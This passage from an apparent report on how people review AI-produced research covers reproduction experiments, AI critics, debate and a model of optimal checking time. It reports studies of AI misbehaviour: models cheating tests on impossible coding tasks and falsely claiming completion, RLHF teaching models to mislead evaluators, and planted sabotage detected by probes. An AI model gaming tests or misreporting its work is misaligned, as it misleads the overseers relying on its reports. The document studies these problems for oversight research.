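An experiment with social scientists used a task closer to checking research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, gave 288 researchers in 103 teams seven hours with a published study, its data and its code. The teams had to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests. Some of the studies contained errors that the organisers already knew about but nobody had made public.

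Teams were randomly assigned to one of three rules for using ChatGPT. Human-only teams could not use it, and AI-assisted teams could use it as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through it and could not read the article, the code or the data themselves.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
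| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams, a statistically significant difference. A major error was one that could in principle affect the study's claims, such as a wrongly defined variable. The AI-assisted teams were also no faster, although their members later said in focus groups that ChatGPT had sped up the work.

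The evidence that ChatGPT made reviewers worse is weaker than the table suggests. The number of major errors found varied widely between teams, and human-only teams who used the statistics program Stata found many more than everyone else. The share of already known errors that a team missed is a steadier measure. AI-assisted teams missed only about 4 percentage points more of these errors than human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than human-only teams.

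By that measure, teams missed 85% of the known errors on average. The paper's estimates imply that even the human-only teams missed about 78%, although they had the code and most of a working day to look for errors. False accusations were rarer, at about 0.7 per team, and did not differ significantly between the groups.

The AI-led result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. Brodeur and colleagues call the 37% a lower bound. The result for AI-assisted teams may hold for longer, because it depends partly on how people behave when they have help. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some participants may have handed part of the responsibility to the AI. But nobody has shown that this happened, and a much better model might find enough errors to make up for it.

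### Critiques written by an AI

A reviewer with general access to a chatbot has to decide what to ask it. AI safety researchers have proposed more structured help, called scalable oversight, so that people can supervise systems that know more or work faster than they do. In the simplest version, an AI lists possible faults in the answer and the reviewer checks each one. This should help because confirming a suggested fault is usually easier than finding it.

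The early experiments supported this with some reservations. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, human judges preferred its critiques to those of paid reviewers 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that weren't there. People working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone and caught about as many bugs.

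Invented problems matter because they raise $s$. Suppose an AI critic helps the reviewer in the first table fix 50% of wrong answers instead of 30%, but its false objections make her spoil 10% of right answers instead of 5%. When the AI is right 80% of the time, her review raises accuracy by 2 points with or without the critic. When the AI is right 95% of the time, her review lowers accuracy by 7 points with the critic and by about 3 without it. If a trial counted only the errors she found, the critic would look like a success in both cases.

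More recent evidence from peer review is mixed. The survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* included 320 usable written comments on the AI reviews at the AAAI conference. Respondents praised the reviews for finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, and complained about factual errors and misreadings. The comments don't show how common either was.

A critique can also anchor the people who read it. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but a narrower spread would be expected if a shared critique drew everyone's attention to the same few points. A reviewer who would have given a 3 without the critique may have seen a serious problem that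 it left out.

An AI critic may also make the same mistakes as the model it criticises. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) raises this problem in a proposal for Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write and rate corrections to social media posts. The proposal would give raters AI tools to check a note's claims, so that they don't judge the note by how persuasive it sounds. But if an AI wrote the note, the checking tool can share its errors and so fail to catch them.

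### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge could reach the right answer to a question too hard for her to answer alone. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, where one adviser argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong.

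Several experiments since 2022 have used questions about a story that the debaters could read in full but the judge could not, so the debaters quoted passages to make their case. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short exchanges of arguments did not make judges more accurate. Longer debates between people worked better in a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, where judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which one person argues for a single answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw neither the story nor a debate.

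Judging a debate about a hidden story is easier than judging most research, because the answer is in the text and a debater can quote the sentence that reveals it. A forecast about an untried training method has no such text to quote, which is one reason debate may help less with a safety assessment.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared two kinds of debate with consultancy and with group discussion. In one of the discussion formats, a person deliberated with two language models, each required to defend one of the two possible statements. Contributions were limited to 50 words in each of three turns. As the title states, human judges corrected their judgements through debate, but weaker AI models acting as judges did not.

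This supports keeping a person as the judge rather than a cheaper model, which a laboratory short of experts might otherwise use. But the participants came from Prolific, a recruitment website for online studies, and needed only English as a first language and a good record on the site. An expert with a firm view of the question might be harder for a debate to sway, whether towards the right answer or away from it.

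### Splitting a claim into parts

A reviewer can also break a large claim into smaller ones and check each separately. "This training method makes the model less deceptive" might become five claims: the code implements the method described, the comparison model had the same data, the test measures deception, the difference is larger than chance would produce, and the result holds for other models. An AI can split the claim, and different specialists can check different parts.

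Splitting a claim into parts makes each part easier to check, but it also gives the reviewer more chances to object wrongly. If a claim has ten parts and she wrongly objects to 5% of correct parts, independently of one another, she will object to something in 40% of entirely correct claims. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and splitting lets her catch 70% of the wrong claims. Rejecting every claim that drew an objection would still lower accuracy by 18 points. Splitting works much better if an objection only leads to a second check of that part.

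A claim can also be wrong even when each of its parts is right. The experts who checked Kosmos's reports, for example, supported a smaller share of its interpretations than of its data analyses. A reviewer who splits a claim into parts also has to check whether the parts together imply the conclusion, and this may be the hardest step.

There is little direct evidence on whether splitting a claim into parts makes expert reviewers more accurate. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the results were better than those of people alone and those of the better of the two alone. This is encouraging but indirect, because the experiments divided the work between people and AI rather than dividing a claim. The analysis was also exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

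### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

An explanation can expose the step where an AI went wrong or make a wrong answer easier to believe. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it came with explanations. But they measured that gain against people working without AI, and people can gain in that sense by simply accepting a good AI's answers, so the result doesn't show that they improved on those answers.

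Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, so both $f$ and $s$ went down. With a very accurate AI, that can raise the reviewer's accuracy even though she is checking less. The reviewer in the first table would do better when the AI is 95% accurate if a smooth explanation persuaded her to stop changing its answers. If a study reports only an improvement in accuracy, readers can't tell whether reviewers checked better or just accepted more of the AI's answers.

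Developers often train language models on human ratings, which can make the problem worse because it rewards answers that people believe as well as answers that are correct. In the 2024 study *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested the effect on reading questions and programming problems. After the model was trained this way, people with limited time accepted more of its wrong answers, although it had not become better at the tasks.

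Better tools may help people find bad explanations. *ExCritique* (2026) presents an interface that shows AI-written explanations alongside automatic measures of their quality. In a controlled study, participants found more problematic cases with it than with a baseline tool, even in a short session. Whether it makes reviewers more accurate also depends on how many sound explanations they marked as problematic.

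### AI judges that see an earlier score

Many of these aids include an AI that judges an answer, and AI judges can be anchored too. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a purported score from an earlier evaluation, which was a random number below the acceptance threshold of 4.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when shown an earlier score, which was random. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and the share of texts that Claude accepted fell by 22 percentage points. Scores for code reviews changed least. The models could not detect that the earlier score was random, so some movement towards it could be reasonable. But for GPT-4.1, which showed the pattern most clearly, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of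 3.9 on the text examined most closely. A judge weighing the earlier opinion sensibly would have reacted more strongly to the 1.0.

The effect on $f$ is clearest in the messaging samples. GPT-4.1 gave the correct label for 48 of the 222 mislabelled samples when it did not see the wrong label, but for only 25 when the prompt included it. In a separate test, the researchers supplied a false label for samples that the small model had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 adopted the false label in 10% of the cases it had got right without it.

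Telling the judge to ignore the earlier evaluation removed the average loss of accuracy on the correctly labelled samples in one test, but did not reduce the drop in scores for a summary in another. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step made that drop larger. The models tested are now well behind the best ones, which may behave differently. A laboratory that uses an AI as a second reviewer can avoid the problem by leaving the earlier score out of the prompt.

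## How much time careful checking takes

The kinds of review described so far take an expert from about half an hour, for reading a proposal, to more than 100 hours, for carrying one out. Some of these times come from software logs or controlled experiments, while others are people's own estimates of how long their work took.

### Reading, tracing and rerunning

Si and colleagues report that reviews of untested ideas took half an hour on average, with a range of five minutes to two hours. In their follow-up study, reviews of finished projects took 52.5 minutes on average. The median times in the two studies were exactly 30 and 45 minutes, so the reviewers were probably estimating their own time. An average of 52.5 minutes leaves little time to rerun a project's experiments, so reviewers in the follow-up study probably relied on the paper for most of the results.

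The closest measurement of how long it takes to trace a citation comes from clinical trials. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 research coordinators copied information from trial protocols into spreadsheets. An AI had already filled in some of the sheets, and the coordinators checked and corrected its entries. Checking and correcting a sheet took a median of 90 minutes per protocol, which is 60% of the 150 minutes it took to fill in an empty one.

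Reviewers work faster if they know where to look. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but somebody should first check the creditor's documents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant that cited the relevant evidence cut review time by 24% to 34% and reduced errors, mostly false alarms. The test files contained few real defects, so it is less clear whether reviewers also missed fewer defects.

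The time needed to rerun an analysis depends heavily on whether the code exists. The social scientists who worked without ChatGPT had the original data and code, and needed 82 minutes on average. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a team that wrote its own code to replicate a 1996 study and spent about 45 hours. The work was difficult partly because the 1996 article did not specify some details, such as how to construct its racism scale.

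AI can also shorten this work. In *AI Copilots for Reproducibility in Science* (2025), two people using an AI system each took about an hour to reproduce experiments for which an earlier team had reported 33 hours. But that hour excludes the time the system spent working through the paper before they began.

| Work | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Review a written proposal | 32 minutes | Probably reviewers' estimates |
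| Review a finished project | 53 minutes | Probably reviewers' estimates |
| Reproduce results with the original data and code | 82 minutes | Experiment |
| Check AI-filled entries against a trial protocol | 90 minutes (median) | Experiment |
| Replicate an analysis with new code | About 45 hours | Team's approximate total |
| Carry out a research idea | 103 hours | Hours for which participants received pay |

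An AI system that supplies working code and data could therefore reduce a week of checking to an afternoon, though the quicker check is less independent. Finding out why an AI's work failed can take longer than any replication in the table. One team spent over a hundred hours on the logs of two agent-written papers.

### Review time as a limit on speed

The best-documented review time comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which experts from 44 occupations graded work that AI models and other professionals had produced for the same tasks. Software logged an average of 109 minutes for graders seeing a task for the first time. Doing the task takes a professional 404 minutes, according to the people who submitted the tasks and the colleagues who checked their estimates. So reviewing a piece of work took about 27% as long as producing it.

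GPT-5 needed only about 4.5 minutes per task, which makes it 90 times faster than a professional if nobody looks at the result. Graders preferred its work to the professional's 39% of the time. Suppose that an expert reviews every answer and redoes the other 61% from scratch. The average time per task is then

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}$$

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. If she instead asks GPT-5 to try again until she gets a good answer, the speed-up is 1.39. With the older GPT-4o, whose work won 12.5% of the time, reviewing and redoing takes longer than doing the task unaided.

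Even a model that never failed would not make this way of working much faster. Lijo (2026) points out in the October preprint *Counting the Bandages* that review and generation alone take 113.5 minutes, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 3.6. Instant answers would raise the limit only to 3.7. GPT-5 is now an old model, but the limit depends on how fast experts review, so it also applies to newer models if people check every answer at the same pace.

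An ordinary check may take less than 109 minutes, because graders compared two or more pieces of work and had to justify their ranking. But a thorough check may take longer, because graders could choose the better piece without finding every error. The speed-ups of 1.12 and 1.39 are too low in one respect, because an answer can be usable without beating the professional's. But they are calculated as if review were perfect, although two graders agreed only 71% of the time, and they leave out the consequences of serious mistakes.

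### More work for each reviewer

When AI makes work faster to produce, reviewers also get more of it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

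| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares don't show how much the total grew. People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many as before, and the additional pull requests went through with an approval but no comment, or with no human review. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

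A study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a reversal requires somebody to notice the problem, and the study did not measure defects directly. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval. That figure includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

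*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears under a different weighting of contributors. Among "fleet operators", a group with stronger signs of automation, the rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% before coding agents came into use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between this group and other developers.

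Developers' own accounts in two surveys agree with these records, though neither survey measured how long reviews took. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers describe fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, and those who used AI to help with reviewing did not report less trouble keeping up. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents reported a growing volume of pull requests and said that low-effort AI submissions from newcomers added to the pressure.

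### How long to look for an error

Since a reviewer can't check everything indefinitely, she needs a rule for when to stop. Lijo, an independent researcher, adapts one from search theory, citing a 1946 report that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy. His model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ | Minutes spent checking one answer | To be found |
| $\kappa$ (kappa) | Average minutes needed to find an error that is there | 5 |
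| $q$ | Share of the AI's answers that contain an error | 10% |
| $R$ | Minutes needed to repair an error the reviewer finds | 10 |
| $c$ | Minutes that an escaped error costs somebody later | 600 |
| $q^\dagger$ | Error rate below which checking does not pay | 0.85% |

If an answer contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

With a $\kappa$ of 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer new errors in each minute than in the one before.

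An extra minute is worth spending if it saves more than a minute on average. Finding an error saves $c - R$ minutes, because the reviewer spends $R$ minutes repairing it and nobody loses $c$ minutes later. When she starts checking, her chance of finding an error is about $q/\kappa$ per minute. Checking therefore pays only if $q(c-R)/\kappa$ is greater than 1, which means that $q$ has to be above

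$$q^\dagger = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

If it is, she should continue until the share of answers with an undetected error has fallen from $q$ to $q^\dagger$. This takes

$$V^* = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^\dagger}$$

minutes, where $V^*$ is the best checking time and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. In the example, $q^\dagger$ is 5/590, or about 0.85%, and an AI that is wrong 10% of the time justifies about 12 minutes of checking.

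| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Answers with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Replacing an AI that errs 10% of the time with one that errs 1% of the time saves the reviewer over 11 minutes per answer, but she misses just as many errors because she checks less. Checking less is the right decision in this model, even though it raises her miss rate from 8.5% to 85%. The reviewed work becomes more accurate only when the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, and by then she has stopped checking.

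Making errors easier to find improves both speed and accuracy in this example. If better citations halved $\kappa$ to 2.5 minutes, the best checking time for the 10% model would fall from 12.3 to 7.9 minutes, and the share of answers with an undetected error would fall from 0.85% to 0.42%.

### The cost of trusting the AI too much

So far the reviewer has known the AI's true error rate. Suppose she believes it is 1% when it is really 10%. She then checks each answer for less than a minute, and 8.5% of the answers still contain an error. Including time spent on repairs, she saves about 12 minutes per answer. But somebody later loses 46 minutes per answer to the additional escaped errors, so the net loss is about 34 minutes per answer.

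If a reviewer trusts the AI too much, a study that timed only her checking would record a large time saving. Someone would have to audit the finished work to find the loss, which may fall on another team months later. Too little trust does less harm. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes per answer, because the extra checking finds a few more errors.

Before a laboratory stops checking altogether, it needs evidence that the AI's error rate is below 0.85%. Lijo calculates that 352 audited answers without an error would give it 95% confidence. If the true rate were 0.85%, the chance of finding no error in $k$ answers would be $(1 - 0.0085)^k$, which falls to 5% at $k = 352$. The result covers only the kind of task that the laboratory audited.

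A model with an error rate of 0.5% is accurate enough to use unchecked, but it has only about a 17% chance of getting through 352 audits without an error. If it fails this test, the laboratory would have to audit more answers.

The figure of 352 also holds only if the auditors never miss an error. With a $\kappa$ of 5, an auditor who spends fifteen minutes per answer misses 5% of errors, and the number of audits needed rises to 371, or about 93 hours of work. The human-only teams in the social science experiment found about 22% of the known errors, and auditors who did no better would need about 1,600 clean audits.

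### Where the model could be wrong

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a reviewer will find any error if she looks for long enough. Suppose instead that she can't find 30% of the AI's errors, however long she looks. For an AI that makes errors in 10% of its answers, the best checking time then falls slightly, from 12.3 to 10.6 minutes, but errors remain in 3.85% of answers rather than 0.85%. Checking for an hour would only lower this to about 3%.

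When a reviewer can't find some kinds of errors, a better model still makes reviewed work more accurate if it makes fewer of them. If the model's error rate fell from 10% to 2% and she still couldn't find 30% of its errors, the share of answers that contain an error after her review would fall from 3.85% to 1.45%. Auditors who can't find these errors either could certify a model that keeps making them.

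Even for errors that reviewers can find, five minutes may be far too short for research. The human-only teams of social scientists had seven hours. If they spent just one of those hours looking for errors and found 22% of them, the formula gives a $\kappa$ of about four hours, and a higher one if they spent longer. The table applies Lijo's formula to an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, with $R$ still at 10 minutes.

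| Average time to find an error | Cost of an escaped error | Best checking time | Answers with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 hours | 12 minutes | 0.85% |
| 4 hours | 10 hours | None | 10% |
| 4 hours | 100 hours | 3 hours 40 minutes | 4.0% |

Under the formula, checking isn't worthwhile if errors take four hours to find and waste ten hours each, even though one answer in ten is wrong. If acting on a wrong claim would waste 100 hours, about the time needed to carry out one research idea, most of an afternoon of checking is justified. A laboratory can't use the 12-minute figure without estimating, for its own work, how long errors take to find and how much harm each one does ($c$). The harm is especially hard to estimate for a safety claim, because it may be much greater than lost working time.

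Lijo tested some of the other assumptions by simulation. His basic model assumes that the reviewer reads for a fixed time even after finding an error. If she stops at the first error instead, she misses errors in slightly fewer answers when the AI model is worse (0.60% at an error rate of 30%, compared with 0.84% at 2%). When he changed the shape of the detection curve, the logarithmic formula no longer held. But overtrust still made reviewers faster and less accurate in 11 of his 12 comparisons, and it never made them slower or more accurate.

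The model also leaves out the correct answers that a reviewer spoils, so it overstates the benefit of checking an accurate AI.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo's only experiment used AI reviewers, so it provides no direct evidence about people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs written by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Each brief contained nine figures, and in some briefs Lijo had changed one. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

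In one part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer had the correct rate, it checked every brief and no errors remained. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. Using the experiment's stated time values, the reviewer saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later losses. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the losses came entirely from making fewer lookups.

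A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified did not solve the problem. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI reviewer wrote that the 3% figure was unverified but did not check anything.

In another part of the study, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and varied it. The reviewer checked more when the rate was higher. Under the formula, checking should increase gradually with the error rate, but in 96% of these 120 reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them.

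The experiment couldn't test the model's most doubtful assumption, because nine lookups were enough to expose every planted error. It also used only one reviewer model on one kind of task. Lijo discloses that Claude helped him write the paper and run the experiment, and that he works on a company's AI software, which the paper does not evaluate.

### Deciding what to check

People also differ in how much checking they think an AI needs. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers, to try an AI system for writing literature reviews. The system requires a person's approval at several stages. After about 15 minutes with it, 22 participants rated their trust in its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" at 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 rated it 3, and 19 rated it 1 or 2.

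By their own account, a third of the participants were willing to accept unchecked summaries. Islam and colleagues did not observe whether participants would do so in a real review, where their names would be on the result. Participants who expected the system to save more time also tended to trust it more, though the correlation was only 0.30. Even when approval is mandatory, a reviewer may approve without reading anything first.

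A laboratory that can't check every claim can check a random sample to estimate $q$, which reviewers need in order to avoid overtrust. If 10 of 100 sampled claims are wrong, the true error rate probably lies between about 5.5% and 17.4%. With Lijo's example values, the best checking time varies only from 9 to 15 minutes across that range. A modest sample is therefore enough to plan ordinary checking, but a laboratory needs hundreds of audits to justify stopping checks altogether.

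Reviewers who check only a sample of claims miss the errors in the rest. Suppose they have an average of three minutes per claim and $\kappa$ is 5. If they spend 15 minutes on each of a random fifth of the claims, they find 19% of all errors. If they spend three minutes on every claim, they find 45%. But this advantage depends on finding errors from the first minute. A reviewer who needs an hour to load the data and rerun the code will find nothing in three minutes, so she will find more errors by checking a few claims properly.

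She can also choose claims by how much other work relies on them. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) defines verification debt as the checking that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim. An unchecked idea creates no debt while everybody treats it as provisional. The debt begins when somebody bases another claim or a decision on the idea, and grows as more work depends on it.

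A deadline makes people likely to postpone careful checking. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams had to produce an empirical paper with AI tools. The tools generated material faster than the teams could evaluate it together. Members also worked in private AI sessions, which made it harder for the others to follow what they had done.

Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest keeping a map of which claims depend on which and who has checked each one. Before each important decision, an accountable person makes sure that somebody has checked the claims it depends on, or openly accepts that some remain unchecked. Their paper is a commentary, and they don't test whether this saves time or catches more errors. Keeping the map up to date would also take work.

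Lijo's formula supports checking such claims for longer. If five later projects rely on a claim, an error in it might waste 3,000 minutes instead of 600. The best checking time then rises from about 12 minutes to 20, and the chance of an undetected error falls from 0.85% to 0.17%. The researcher considering a new method to reduce deception could first check whether the benchmark measures deception at all, because every score in the AI's report depends on that.

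## Why errors in AI-written alignment research may survive expert review

A benchmark meant to measure deception can give consistent scores without measuring it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that mistakes like this could build up unnoticed once AI systems do most alignment research. They fear that a safety assessment, an overall estimate of how likely an AI system is to be safe, could pass extensive human review and still be badly wrong.

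Under one plan, a laboratory uses its current AI agents, alongside human researchers, to work out how to align the next generation of agents and to assess whether that generation is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the laboratory deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. Later assessments therefore depend on earlier ones. As an illustration, if each assessment had a 95% chance of being right provided that the previous ones were, the chance that five in a row were right would be 77%.

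### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Alignment researchers have to study proxies, because nobody can safely give an advanced AI system the chance to do serious harm and see what it does.
2. Deciding what a proxy shows about the real system is a judgement on which experts make systematic mistakes.
3. These mistakes will be harder to find in AI-written research than in human research.
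4. People may not discover a mistake until the laboratory has deployed the system, when it could be too late to correct.

Errors can survive review even if the AI is not "scheming", which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, but such agents can still make false claims. The paper cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. Reviewers can catch most of these failures today by running the code. Agents may do the same on tasks where reviewers have no code to run.

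The proxies include honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models in which researchers have deliberately implanted a flaw. Researchers clearly need proxies for the worst behaviour. Milder misbehaviour is visible in ordinary use, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that it is often easy to catch in current models, which tend to write out their intentions or act openly. They expect it to become harder to catch as models improve.

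Some errors are also discovered later than others. Physicists have corrected many errors of judgement because they could test their ideas and try again, while psychologists, whose hypotheses are harder to verify, have had less success. A laboratory that releases a system gradually will learn about mistakes that cause small failures, but it won't learn in time about a failure that appears only when the system has a chance to do serious harm.

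### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The premise about expert judgement depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy research tasks. The scale from crisp to fuzzy comes from Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bowkis and colleagues also consider how well people can supervise a fuzzy task.

| Kind of task | How to recognise it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
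| Crisp | It has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree | Write code that runs a given honesty test on two models |
| Fuzzy but easy to supervise | It has no exact criteria, but people judge it well | Decide whether a model's reply insults the user |
| Fuzzy and hard to supervise | It has no clear criteria, and human judgement is systematically flawed | Decide how much an experiment on a model with an implanted flaw reveals about the next system |

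Projects that look well defined usually involve judgement calls. For example, an agent that searches for bad behaviour in a model has to choose which behaviours to look for, build situations that might provoke them, interpret what the model does and decide how to present the results. A reviewer can confirm that the code runs and still miss that the agent looked for the wrong behaviours.

Experts may disagree about a fuzzy task, which shows that the answer is uncertain. But when they all err in the same direction, their agreement hides the error, and asking more experts doesn't help. Shared errors also make it difficult to establish which tasks are hard to supervise, because measuring a flaw in human judgement requires knowing the right answer.

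Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether as evidence that whole fields can misjudge a question. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through this medium, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. The example shows that able people can share a mistake for decades, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

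The experiments on untested research ideas are closer to the task of reviewing alignment research. Panels of specialists did no better than chance at picking the better of two ideas, and reviewers in the Stanford studies overestimated how well AI-written ideas would turn out. Some of that overestimate was probably luck, but the rest looks like a systematic error in the AI's favour. Both findings are about questions that an experiment could settle within months. Nobody has measured how well experts judge what can be learned from a proxy about a more advanced system.

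### Training that rewards approval

The most developed argument that AI mistakes will be harder to see is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings. Raters mark an answer down only for the mistakes they notice, so over many rounds of training, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the kinds that raters miss.

Suppose an AI makes 100 wrong claims, 80 of them obviously wrong and 20 subtly wrong, and reviewers miss 10% of the obvious errors and 80% of the subtle ones. They miss 24 claims in all. If training the AI then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, 28 wrong claims remain, and reviewers miss about 17 of them. The miss rate rises from 24% to 60% even though reviewers miss fewer claims in total.

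Expert reviewers' approval of a single claim has become weaker evidence in one way, because they catch a smaller share of wrong claims. But fewer wrong claims get past them than before. Training does real damage only if it increases the number of subtle mistakes or makes the same mistakes more convincing.

The main evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach models to mislead people comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared small models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, and could see both the story and the model's argument. In the other, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests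 on it.

Wen and colleagues used automatic scores instead of human raters during training. They tried two scores for the story questions and one for programming.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, predicted ratings of arguments about such stories | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
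| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness. Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from easy questions dropping out. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 for the untrained version's) and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, while the untrained version's typically failed the first one.

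A model that the team rewarded for actual correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong, so the problem came from what the training rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but on Wen and colleagues' model the probe did little better than guessing. A laboratory could therefore detect planted sabotage reliably and still miss mistakes that arose from training for approval.

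### A later test of the 2024 study

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe serious problems they found in the study's code. In the story task, the automatic score never took the story into account. During training, the model was given only the opening of each story, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mainly improve at sounding correct.

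They then repeated the training with the chatbot-preference score, giving both the model and the scorer the full story. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, although it no longer fell as the score went up. The missing text therefore mattered, but it doesn't fully explain the original result.

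This retest covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short and that a length limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't run a corrected version. The original team told them it had limited the information intentionally, because human raters often can't read everything either. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this, but they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

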